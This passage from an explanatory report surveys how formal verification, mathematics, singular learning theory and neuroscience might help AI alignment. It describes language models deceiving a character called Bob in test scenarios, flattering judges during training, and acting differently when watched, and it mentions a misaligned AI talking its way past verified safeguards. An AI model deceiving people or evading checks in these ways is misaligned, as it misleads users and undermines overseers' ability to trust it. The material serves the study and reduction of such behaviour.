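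Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, blames the earlier lack of impact on scale. The best-known verified operating-system kernel, seL4, has 8,700 lines of C code and about 165,000 lines of proof, or about 19 lines of proof per line of code. When its developers added one feature, repairing the proofs took around a person-year. Donaldson says the frontier models of late 2025 made a clear difference. With their help, he proved a sizeable result in Lean, a proof-writing language he had never used.

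Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Anthropic, working with the formal-methods company Theorem, used its model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing widely used software. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that the proofs ran to 180 million lines, about a thousand times as many as for seL4.

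Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where fuzzing feeds input into a library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They guarantee that for any input under 64 MB, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, provided that the computer behaves like the model of a RISC-V processor and Linux used in the proofs. This is much narrower than proving the libraries correct, because a library that returned the wrong answer could still meet these guarantees.

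The specifications were also unusually easy to obtain. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted existing fuzz tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved them, finding and fixing hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to its published standard. In both cases, people had specified the correct behaviour years earlier by writing the tests and agreeing on the standard, whereas nobody has written a standard for an AI system that pursues what its users intend.

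So human experts now add less by writing proofs and more by deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe an engineer at Anthropic who had an AI model formalise some of the company's code and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They welcome this as a way to find bugs but don't think it settles whether the code is correct. They think the bottleneck has moved to specifications, formal models and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to think experts are still needed, but Donaldson also finds specifications harder to write than some enthusiasts have claimed.

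There is less evidence about how much a specialist outperforms others using the same AI. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon (2026)* documents one formal-methods specialist directing a fleet of AI agents that produced verified work ranging from applications down to hardware. The paper does not claim that others could do the same. Donaldson was new to Lean but had spent more than a decade learning what a useful theorem looks like. A fair test would give specialists and ordinary programmers the same models and task.

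The shift from proofs to specifications also weakens the own-field argument in one respect. Verification experts can state a requirement precisely and spot loopholes in it, but an electrical engineer is more likely to know which requirements a power grid needs. ARIA has also sought out social scientists to study how people affected by a system could agree on acceptable risks. As AI takes over the proofs, the scarce knowledge may increasingly lie outside formal methods.

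### What the bet needs

The original bet depended on several conditions all holding. The models had to include whatever a highly capable AI could exploit, and the specifications had to rule out the outcomes that people would regret. AI systems had to find proofs about other systems that contain neural networks, in a form that a trusted checker could verify. The leading AI companies had to accept the gatekeeper and its safety tax, the extra cost or lost performance of building a system safely. Progress in AI has made the proofs much more likely. However, ARIA now thinks the gatekeeper is less likely, and making proofs easier to produce does little to help with the models or specifications.

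The cybersecurity bet needs less, and it can succeed one component at a time. A firewall has a fairly clear job, so experts have a good chance of specifying it. The hardware must still behave as the proof assumes, operators must install the verified version, and somebody must update the proofs as the code changes. To reduce the risk from misaligned AI, the verified parts must also block the routes such an AI would take, and it could bypass them by persuading someone with access to let it in.

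A formal-methods expert who expects mainstream alignment to fail should pay most attention to Ammann's question about whether frontier models will stay steerable, because the programme relies on those models to write its software and proofs and to help with its specifications. The checker protects against bad proofs, but if the models become untrustworthy, people will have to write and examine the specifications without relying on the models.

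## Mathematicians and the Mathematical AI Safety Institute

Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, in July 2026. When asked after the ceremony what he would do next, he said he was starting a job at OpenAI, as Cohen reported in *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (2026). He was going to work on AI safety, and in September he announced that he had also co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) to bring other mathematicians into the field.

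ARIA funded category theorists because it had a use for category theory. Tsimerman is betting more broadly that research mathematicians can help with a problem nobody yet knows how to state precisely.

### A job at OpenAI and an independent institute

According to Timothy Gowers's *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Tsimerman left mathematical research because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed and because he was very worried that AI could kill everyone. In 2025, he and the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch had published a classification of the ways this might happen.

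He once wrote that he spends nearly all his time solving problems, and he worried that a proof of the general Zilber–Pink conjecture, which extends the one he won the medal for helping to prove, would make his main research area disappear. Everyone in it would have to find new problems, which he called disorienting and exhausting. *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, recounts this and adds that one of his students, now at Anthropic, had just used an AI model to refute the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture overnight.

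Tsimerman chose OpenAI because he thinks a machine-learning laboratory is the best place to work on safety, as Rieger reported in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (2026). He is also scientific director of MAISI, a separate organisation. MAISI has an initial US$10 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from people who build frontier models, according to Hemmadi's *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (2026). It has no affiliation with any company and will begin its first full research semester in January 2027, as Be Giant reported in *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*.

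He took leave from Toronto to work at OpenAI, then took on the institute role as well. Neither Hemmadi nor Be Giant explains how he will divide his time, or whether he will still work for OpenAI once the visitors arrive. His connection to OpenAI could help the visitors learn what happens inside a laboratory, but it also ties their scientific director to one of the companies whose products they are supposed to make safe.

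The visitors are taking a much smaller risk than Tsimerman because they can spend a semester finding out whether their tools apply to alignment, then go home if they don't. MAISI plans to run seminars and working groups on existing theories, and to publish through lecture notes and blogs when journals would be too slow. Tsimerman told Be Giant that he would be thrilled if somebody else solved the problem before the institute opened.

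### Working without the right ideas

Tsimerman mainly argues that "we don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence", and that mathematicians are used to building things without knowing the answers. His example is a trained neural network, a huge pile of numbers from which researchers would like to extract what the network has learned and how it makes decisions. In *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (2026), he argues that mathematics is critical to rigorously understanding a technology's foundations.

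This is partly a claim about temperament. A mathematician who has spent years stuck on a conjecture may be less likely than Wentworth's newcomer to give up a hard problem for an easier one. But the conjecture had a precise statement, and everyone in the field agreed on what would count as a proof. A mathematician who is comfortable working without an answer may be much less comfortable when the problem itself has not been defined.

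Some mathematicians specialise in finding the right question. They invent definitions, and a good definition can make a confusing subject manageable. This skill is probably the most relevant to alignment, but a Fields Medal for proving a conjecture is only indirect evidence of it.

A mathematician who writes as alkjash notes that mathematicians contributed to cryptography, ballistics and operations research during the Second World War, and argues that AI safety offers an even wider range of problems. The precedent shows that mathematicians can move quickly into urgent applied work, but wartime codebreakers could tell when they had succeeded because they could read the message.

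### Gowers's eight million lives

Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, sits on MAISI's scientific advisory panel. He writes that he is not an expert on AI risk and was less concerned about it than Tsimerman when he joined. He does not know how worried he should be, but because the stakes are so high, he wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the risk. He agrees with Tsimerman that mathematicians' training suits them to the work.

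Gowers also reports that Tsimerman readily admits an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than a better theory, especially in the short term, but replies that the problem needs everyone who can help. Gowers reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

The figure is 0.1% of a world population of about 8.2 billion, so it assumes that the risk falls by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.9%. If mathematicians instead reduced a 10% risk by a thousandth of its size, to 9.99%, the expected number would be about 820,000.

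This expected-value argument multiplies a small change in probability by a very large number of lives, and the result would be the same if people in any other field made the same change. Comparative advantage depends on what people give up, which the calculation leaves out. Suppose a group of mathematicians could cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points through theory or by 0.3 points through campaigning for a treaty. The theory would save eight million lives in expectation, but they would forgo another 16 million by choosing it. They may be poor campaigners, though, in which case theory could be the better choice.

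The 0.1% is also an assumption. Nobody has estimated how much a semester of mathematics would reduce the risk, and mathematicians could increase it by helping companies build more capable systems. If mathematicians had a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by 0.15, the expected benefit would be zero.

By Gowers's reasoning, an option can be worth taking even if it isn't the best one for humanity as a whole, particularly for people whose usual work has become less valuable. This answers one common objection, that working on safety theory is pointless when a treaty would do more.

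### What AI's results do to the trade-off

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that by 21 September the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem (one of the seven Millennium Prize problems) and more than 100 other long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics. Be Giant's *Is this the end of math as we know it?* reports that on 6 October the company released 372 results on open questions in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

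When Tsimerman joined OpenAI, the machine-learning professor Luca Ambrogioni joked that it was like hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager. The joke is an objection from comparative advantage, because such a move would take far more from football than it would add to project management. But if AI can prove the theorems that a mathematician would have proved, that mathematician's departure is a smaller loss to mathematics than it would once have been.

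The same progress may also reduce what the mathematician can add to AI safety. Suppose someone can contribute 10 units of value a year in mathematics or 2 in safety theory, counting only what AI could not do without them:

| | Value added in mathematics | Value added in safety theory | Mathematics given up per unit of safety theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI results | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| AI replaces 60% of the contribution to mathematics only | 4 | 2 | 2 |
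| AI replaces 60% of both contributions | 4 | 0.8 | 5 |

An engineer who gives up 4 equally valuable units of engineering for each unit of safety theory has the comparative advantage in safety theory in the first and third cases, and the mathematician has it in the second. AI's success in mathematics therefore strengthens the case for mathematicians moving to safety only if AI replaces less of the safety work they would do than of their mathematics.

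AI might well replace less of the work of finding definitions than of proving theorems. Proofs are easy to check, which helps in training AI to produce them, but researchers have no similar check on whether a new definition captures something important. alkjash cites the view that humans now mainly add "research taste", the ability to choose good questions and formal descriptions, and thinks nobody has better taste than mathematicians. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) opens with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves.

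If that is right, though, mathematics still needs people too. In October the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to the rise of AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are partners in the effort, which will pay mathematicians to evaluate AI-produced research. By then OpenAI's repository held 719 manuscripts. The same month, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss the future of their profession. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) lists their recommendations, including that subject experts guide libraries of computer-checked proofs and that partnerships be formed with industry and government to advance AI safety, among other goals.

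This makes it hard to argue both that mathematicians have little left to do in mathematics and that their judgement is indispensable to alignment. Anyone who thinks mathematical taste will remain valuable should explain why it is worth more in alignment than in understanding 719 new manuscripts. The obvious answer is that misunderstanding a powerful AI system could be catastrophic, while the manuscripts can wait. That is a good reason to move into alignment, but like Gowers's argument, it is based on the stakes rather than on comparative advantage.

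How long any such advantage lasts also matters. The model that settled Navier–Stokes had existed for less than a month, and MAISI's first visitors will spend a semester learning the field.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory already gives some mathematicians a route from their own specialty into alignment. Sumio Watanabe founded the theory by using algebraic geometry to study statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. *Announcing Timaeus*, which introduced a research organisation built around the theory, presents the theory as a natural bridge between alignment and established sciences, and as a way to bring experienced scientists into alignment through concrete projects.

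The central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which describes how quickly good parameter settings become scarce as the standard for "good" gets stricter. For example, suppose a tiny network has two parameters, a and b, and multiplies an input x by both, so its prediction is abx. If the correct answer is always 0, the network is perfect whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the perfect settings form a cross on a graph with a and b as axes. The two lines meet at a singularity, where the usual formulas of statistics fail.

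An ordinary two-parameter model has one best setting, and its error grows as the square of the distance from that setting. The settings with excess error below a small ε fill a disc whose area is proportional to ε. For the cross, the error is (ab)² and the area shrinks roughly as √ε. The learning coefficient λ is the exponent of ε in these areas, so it is 1 for the ordinary model and ½ for the cross, even though both have two parameters. If a and b each run from −1 to 1 and ε is 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the region around the cross has an area of about 0.22. A solution with a smaller λ takes up more of the parameter space and is simpler in that sense.

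Watanabe showed how simplicity competes with accuracy. In Bayesian learning, each region of parameter settings has a free energy F, and regions with lower free energy get more of the probability. After n training examples,

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the average error per example at the best setting in the region. (The full formula has smaller terms as well.) Suppose a crude solution has λ = 20 and a detailed one has λ = 50, but the crude solution's error is higher by 0.001 per example. With 100,000 examples, the crude solution has the lower free energy. With a million, the detailed one does. The switch comes at about 386,000 examples, when 0.001n equals 30 log n.

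To see why alignment researchers care, suppose one region contains networks that give true answers and another contains networks that give the answers human judges want to hear. If the judges never make mistakes during training, both regions have the same L, and the one with the smaller λ gets more of the probability. If the judges are sometimes wrong, the second region has the lower L, and with enough data it will be favoured even if the truthful region has the smaller λ. In principle, someone who could measure λ for both regions could predict which kind of network training is likely to produce.

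Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model. Researchers estimate a local version by repeatedly nudging the trained weights at random, keeping them close to where they started, and measuring how much the error rises on average:

estimated λ = (n / log n) × (average error after nudging − original error).

If many directions barely affect the error, the estimate is low.

Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a small two-layer language model in 2024. Changes in the estimate divided training into stages, which matched changes in what the model could do. The model first learned which words tend to follow each other, then common longer phrases, and later formed the circuit that lets it continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Edmund Lau, who spoke on the theory at the University of Sydney in November 2025, had recently worked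 on experiments with the Pythia language models. In those experiments, the estimated coefficient closely tracked how far researchers could compress a model before its performance suffered.

These results suggest that the coefficient measures something real about language models, but they concern how models learn to continue patterns and how well they survive compression, not alignment. Researchers cannot work out a network's goals from a single number for complexity, and a truthful network and a flattering one could have the same λ. To apply the formula to these networks, researchers would first have to know which parameter settings are honest, which is most of the original problem. The formula also describes ideal Bayesian learning, whereas companies train networks by taking many small steps that reduce the error, and it is still unclear how closely the two correspond.

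The next step depends on the hypothesis, proposed in abstracts for the Sydney talks, that the geometry of a model's errors encodes the structure of its internal computation, so that Bayesian learning can in principle distinguish one algorithm from another. If researchers could read that structure reliably, they might find the parts of a network that respond when the model is being watched. So far, the experiments have worked best on behaviour researchers already knew how to recognise.

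For an algebraic geometer, this is still a good example of betting on one's own field. Training in geometry helps with understanding λ, and the work has produced measurements that other people can check. It is less clear whether the next advance needs more geometry or someone who can define deception well enough to look for it.

### Whether alignment is a mathematical problem yet

Mathematicians have been invited to work on alignment before. In the early 2010s the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argued that alignment was more a mathematical problem than a programming one, and tried to break it into pieces that mathematicians would enjoy. MIRI later largely gave up on finishing its technical research in time.

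One line of work from that period shows the attraction. Two programs that can read each other's code play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each program follows the rule "cooperate if I can prove that the other program will cooperate". The programs do cooperate, even though each proof seems to need the other one first. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. By this theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. When S is "both programs cooperate", each program can therefore find the proof it needs.

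The result is correct and surprising, and alkjash recommends the area to mathematicians for its beauty. But the result requires programs simple enough to prove things about. Arbitrary programs are usually too hard to prove things about, and nobody knows how to state the corresponding theorem for a neural network with billions of weights. The mathematics is tractable because it leaves out much of what makes real AI systems hard to trust, so the streetlight objection applies here too.

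Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work at MIRI, thinks the invitation is premature. He sees alignment as mostly a conceptual problem about what minds are, so he thinks people who have gone from treating it as programming to treating it as mathematics need to change their view again. He estimates that even three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would not come close to a solution. He suspects newcomers miss the parts that matter because few people keep a large, unresolved question in view for years while revising their basic ideas about it. He would rather see talented scientists work on increasing human intelligence.

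Another critic in the same 2026 discussion gave a more specific reason. Decision theorists sometimes need to reason about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. No such situation exists, so there is nothing to study until someone decides, on philosophical grounds, which properties such reasoning should have. Progress is possible, but it requires turning the question into mathematics without losing its relevance to AI.

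David Manheim, another researcher in AI safety, replied that he and others had for years been pointing out work that mathematicians could do. He named ARIA's mathematical foundations, Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic research and new work by a group called Resolution. The alignment writer Wei Dai had warned that people with great technical skill but little strategic judgement can enter the field and make matters worse. Manheim thought these approaches avoided the main harms Dai had described.

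Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, has collected problems for other mathematicians to try. While he was writing a survey that invited mathematicians into AI safety, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems. He organised them into eight research agendas and published them as a shared repository called Math for AI Safety.

Manheim and Levine have a good answer to the objection that mathematicians would have nothing to do, but they have not answered Benson-Tilsen, who could accept every problem in Levine's collection as well posed and still doubt that the solutions would matter. Applying Wentworth's test to each problem in the repository takes knowledge of AI as well as mathematical taste.

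Levine's collection also complicates the claim that humans will keep choosing the questions, because AI systems wrote its problems. They may soon solve many of them too. If the problems are good, AI is acquiring some of the taste that alkjash considers the mathematicians' advantage, but if many are poor, people with that taste can usefully select the few worth solving.

Benson-Tilsen's objection is strong against a mathematician who wants a list of problems to solve, but weaker against one who is willing to work on the concepts. Mathematicians have often started with a vague idea, such as continuity or computation, and found a definition that made it precise. Alan Turing had to define computation before he could prove that some problems are uncomputable. "Pursuing what the user intends" may not turn out to have a similarly precise definition, but looking for one is as much mathematics as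 philosophy.

### Conditions for the mathematicians' bet

At least part of what makes an AI system safe or unsafe must be possible to state precisely, and someone must work out how before companies deploy systems they cannot control. Mathematicians can help only if they find something that alignment researchers and AI models have not. Spending a semester with the people who build the models is a reasonable way to test this, but it could also teach the mathematicians to see the problem as those people do.

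A theorem must also apply to the networks that companies train, or at least lead to a measurement that does. The companies must then act on the result, for example by delaying a model when the measurement looks bad. Tsimerman's position at OpenAI might make that easier, but neither he nor MAISI can require companies to act.

Finally, the mathematics has to help safety more than it helps build more capable AI. The two can be hard to separate. In singular learning theory, for example, a method that measures how far a model can shrink could also let powerful models run with less compute. A mathematician who joins a company faces this difficulty more directly, because colleagues can use a better theory of learning for whatever they are building.

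MAISI could test its ideas early on small models, some honest and some that other researchers have trained to deceive their users. The mathematicians would have to tell them apart from the weights alone. Success would not prove that the method works on systems more capable than people, but a visiting professor would learn something useful from a failure before the semester ended.

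## Neuroscience and safety research based on the brain

Some human brains produce people who are honest and kind even when nobody is checking. This gives neuroscientists a working example of a well-intentioned system, which mathematicians trying to define a well-intentioned AI lack. Three projects build on this in different ways. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, is trying to work out how the brain produces social motives, so that programmers can build something similar into a future AI that learns the way the brain does. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap, lists seven ways neuroscience could help. AE Studio has trained existing language models to process statements about other people more like the way they process statements about themselves.

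### Byrnes and the brain's innate drives

Byrnes has a doctorate in physics from Berkeley and worked as a physicist before he turned to AI safety, according to Foresight Institute's *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*. He then spent years reading neuroscience textbooks, the kind of retraining that experts should avoid under the own-field argument.

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, one part learns from experience, much like a neural network that starts with random weights, and the other is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals, priorities and reward signals that shape the learning. Byrnes places the centre of the learning part in the cortex. The hardwired part makes eating rewarding when we are hungry, for example, and he thinks it also gives rise to compassion and the wish to follow norms.

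It is hard to see how hardwired circuits could do this, because the cortex builds its own concepts and doesn't label them. When a woman learns that a friend admires her, some pattern of activity in her cortex represents the news, but her genes could not have specified that pattern in advance. The news still feels good, so the innate circuits must have some way to detect what the learned ones represent. Byrnes published a proposed mechanism in 2024.

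Programmers of a brain-like AI would face a similar problem. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes explains that their code would contain a slot for a reward function, and that the wrong choice would produce an AI callously indifferent to people. He hopes they could fill the slot with something modelled on human social instincts. He reasons that no plan will help if humans can't bring about a good future, and that if they can, sufficiently human-like AI systems probably can too.

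In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes calls the few people who turn out wise and kind an existence proof for this approach. But they became kind while living at human speed, among other people with roughly equal power. His biggest concern about the approach is that the instincts may work only under those conditions.

He also found neuroscience much easier than alignment. Neuroscientists already have a great deal of experimental evidence, he writes, and know that an answer exists. Nobody has built a brain-like AI to experiment on, and the alignment problem may have no solution. He compares his 2025 work on alignment to wading waist-deep through mud. This is discouraging for neuroscientists who hope their expertise will be most of what they need.

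### Sympathy, approval and pride

Byrnes spent four months of 2026 applying his theory directly to AI and published the results in July as *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He proposes two rewards. Sympathy Reward would make it pleasant for an AI to think that someone it regards as a friend is feeling pleasure, and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. Approval Reward is the same mechanism in the special case where the friend is thinking about the AI. He thinks that in people it leads to a wish to be liked and eventually to pride in being a certain kind of person. Both rewards have counterparts directed at enemies, which produce spite and a taste for picking fights, and he would leave those out.

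Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because an AI that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Byrnes relies on pride to prevent this. He expects some range of settings to work, where sympathy is strong enough to have an effect but not so strong that it overrides everything else, but he doesn't know where that range lies.

A toy calculation shows how that range could move. Let s be the strength of sympathy, and suppose the AI rates each plan by

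score = s × pleasure + pride.

Helping people on their own terms produces 3 units of pleasure and 2 of pride. Drugging them produces 10 units of pleasure and −6 of pride. If s is the weight the AI gives to pleasure relative to pride, it prefers drugging when 10s − 6 is more than 3s + 2, which happens when s is above about 1.14. If the AI then invents a drug that produces 1,000 units of pleasure and the same −6 of pride, it prefers drugging whenever s is above about 0.008, so values of s between about 0.008 and 1.14 are no longer safe.

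The AI would need a kind of pride that it doesn't trade against pleasure in this way. Byrnes thinks people have something like this. For example, they can want to be someone a cartoon character would approve of, and they can't brainwash the character into approving. But he worries that human honesty may depend on some chance of getting caught, which a vastly more powerful AI could eliminate. He argues both sides in an imaginary dialogue and concludes that pride can survive extreme power, but only if the designers set it up correctly.

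The AI would also have to care about the right beings. People seem to have innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking, but these can respond to the wrong things or fail to respond to the right ones. An AI that copied them might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears, or care as little about humans as humans do about bacteria.

Byrnes considers two ways an AI could develop pride in honesty. The first is to want the approval of a person who values honesty, but seeming honest earns the same approval and is easier to learn than being honest. He prefers the second, which starts from an innate dislike of confusion that he thinks could develop into pride in understanding things and explaining them clearly. He explains his own scruples about honesty this way, and admits that familiarity may be part of the appeal. The resulting "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" would study the danger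 from other AI systems and tell people what their options were. Byrnes calls this his favourite plan but says he expects it to fail.

One unsolved problem is when to stop teaching an AI. Suppose it learns honesty from people who label its statements as honest or dishonest. If the labelling never stops, the AI will eventually reach unfamiliar situations in which the labels are no longer accurate. But if people stop, the AI's understanding of the world will keep changing until what it learned from them means something different. Byrnes leans towards continuing to teach, as human societies do.

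Next, he wants to combine his theory of innate drives with the large literature on personality to explain why people differ. If he could show how differences in those drives make one person care about truth and another about status, AI programmers might know which settings to copy. A specialist in personality or its genetics would have an advantage in this work.

A reader of the July notes suggested training AI systems to be risk-averse, a solution that needs no neuroscience. Such a system would take a small, guaranteed payment over a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes replied that it would also take a guaranteed payment for advice that sounds good over the risk of giving honest advice that people might reject.

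Of the three projects, this one depends most on getting the neuroscience right. Engineers could build sympathy and approval rewards even if Byrnes has misidentified the circuits that make people kind. But then the existence of kind people would no longer be evidence that the rewards work.

### Seven routes from the brain to safer AI

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, assessed a much wider set of ideas, some of which had appeared only in blog posts and short presentations. The Amaranth Foundation, which funds neuroscience, released the roadmap. Mineault and colleagues looked for particular features of the brain worth reproducing, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate, and did not want to copy the whole brain, flaws included. Their summary, *NeuroAI for AI safety*, lists seven routes, of which only three clearly apply to the kinds of AI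 that companies already build.

| Route | What researchers would do | AI it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory systems | Model the senses and find out what makes perception robust | Existing kinds, if the features carry over |
| Embodied digital twins | Train simulated brains on recordings and give them simulated bodies | The simulations themselves |
| Biophysical models | Simulate a brain in detail from its wiring and activity | The simulations themselves |
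| Cognitive architectures | Scale up Bayesian models of human thought | New kinds |
| Fine-tuning on brain data | Bring an AI system's internal representations closer to people's | Existing kinds |
| The brain's loss functions | Infer what brains learn to optimise | Kinds that learn from rewards |
| Interpretability | Use methods from neuroscience to examine neural networks | Existing kinds |

The sixth route overlaps with Byrnes's work, and Byrnes thanks Adam Marblestone, one of the roadmap's authors, among his collaborators and test readers. Part of the roadmap's table, which RealKM (2026) reprinted, assigns a safety aim to each route. Learning the brain's loss functions would help specify what an AI should do, and interpretability would help people check what it is doing.

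Neuroscientists know which recordings a project would need, from which animals and brain areas, and how much data would be enough. The two simulation routes depend completely on that knowledge, while interpretability depends on it least, since machine-learning researchers can look inside artificial networks without recording neurons. Many of the people useful to this work will have training in both neuroscience and machine learning. Patrick Mineault, the lead author, has a doctorate in neuroscience and has worked at Google, Meta and Mila, a machine-learning institute, according to Devcon's *Patrick Mineault*.

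Mineault and colleagues accept that neuroscience has so far moved much too slowly to influence AI. By their figures, recording capacity doubles every 5.2 years for electrodes and every 1.6 years for imaging, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. At those rates, over five years electrode recording capacity would roughly double, imaging capacity would grow about ninefold, and AI computing power would grow 64- to 1,024-fold.

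These rates are not directly comparable, because a safety method might need only a fixed amount of brain data, however large AI systems become. They are still a serious problem for the simulation routes, which need far more data than anyone has. They matter less for interpretability, or for ideas drawn from experiments neuroscientists have already done. Byrnes mostly works from existing results, though he suspects a complete account of human emotions might require a full wiring diagram of the brain and much work to interpret it.

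The roadmap calls for a national laboratory, a non-profit or a start-up to build the shared tools and collect the data. It argues that the money would help treat neurological disease even if it did little for AI safety. That may persuade a funder, but it doesn't make the research any more likely to improve AI safety.

Mineault and colleagues revised their roadmap in April 2025. That August, the US National Science Foundation held a workshop that led to another roadmap, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), for using neuroscience to make AI more capable. It calls for AI that learns more robustly, deals better with the physical world and uses less energy and data. Mineault and colleagues had warned that their field usually concentrated on capabilities, and had presented safety as its neglected opportunity.

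### Training a model to treat others like itself

AE Studio's project is the only one of the three with experimental results on language models. According to Foresight Institute's *Self-Other Overlap*, research on empathy and altruism heavily inspired the project. Marc Carauleanu, who leads it, previously studied AI deception and what cognitive science could offer alignment.

Brain scans of people who have performed extreme acts of altruism show more overlap than usual between their responses to their own distress and to other people's in the anterior insula. People with psychopathic traits show less overlap in response to pain and are more likely to deceive. Drawing on these findings, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) asked in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* whether increasing a similar overlap inside an AI model would make it more honest.

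They gave a model pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. In one, the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob wants to steal the object and the model has to suggest a room to him. At one chosen layer, each prompt produces a list of d numbers, called activations. The training adjusts the model to reduce the average squared difference between the two lists:

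loss = (1/d) × Σ (selfᵢ − otherᵢ)².

If the lists were (0.2, 0.9, −0.4) and (0.2, 0.1, −0.4), the loss would be 0.64 / 3, or about 0.21. The model gets no label for which answer is honest.

In the test, the model and Bob both want the more expensive of two objects, and Bob asks which room it is in. Sending him to the cheaper object counts as deception. Carauleanu and colleagues repeated the training five times and tested each trained model on 250 versions of the question. They also tested the models on a new story about a treasure hunt. Before training, all three models deceived Bob almost every time in that story.

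| Model | Deceptive answers before training | When asked to be honest | After training | After training, treasure hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

Training took about 65 minutes in total on a single graphics processor. The two larger models lost about 5% of their score on a general test of ability, and Mistral lost nothing. An earlier version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, with Mistral as its only language model, reported a fall from 95.2% to 15.9%. The much higher starting rate for the same model suggests that this rate depends heavily on the details of the test.

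The results are impressive for a method that requires so few resources, but critics noticed that an AI needs to distinguish a user's aims from its own. If a user asks for a sandwich, the AI should make it for the user, not for itself. In the burglar test, Bob has the same aim as the model, so a model that confused Bob with itself would name the right room without being any more honest. A better test would give them different aims. Suppose the model's aim is to get a vase for itself, it has orders to protect a lamp, and Bob asks for the lamp. An honest model would direct him to the lamp, whereas one that assumed he shared its aims would direct him to the vase.

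Carauleanu and colleagues checked whether the trained models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. When asked where Bob thought an object was, two models were always right and the largest was right 95.2% of the time. But this only tests whether the models could keep track of beliefs. The University of Vienna's *New Paper on Self-Other Distinction* (2024) describes a study of how people distinguish themselves from others in movement, thought and emotion. Ability in one of these areas did not correlate with ability in the others. If AI models are similar, a model could keep track of Bob's beliefs and still confuse his wishes with its own. A neuroscientist might be more likely than a machine-learning researcher to think of testing this.

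It is also unclear whether overlap caused the improvement. In Gemma, deceptive answers fell by about 91 percentage points, but the difference between self and other did not change on the measure the team first used. The team then examined different layers and found the difference had shrunk there. They didn't compare the method with ordinary training on honest answers, or with the same training on pairs of prompts about two other people. Either comparison would have helped show whether the idea from neuroscience mattered.

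In a separate experiment, Carauleanu and colleagues trained small networks to play a game in which one player could lure another into a trap. Honest players had more overlap than deceptive ones, and with at least 500 games per player, overlap alone distinguished them every time. A reliable sign of deception inside a large model would be valuable, but these networks had only two layers of 64 artificial neurons.

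Other researchers have since reduced deception without neuroscience. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses ordinary reinforcement learning over whole conversations. It compares several measures of deception with human ratings. The best measure, which is based on the listener's beliefs, has a correlation of 0.79 with those ratings. This measure is closer to what people mean by deception than the choice of a room is.

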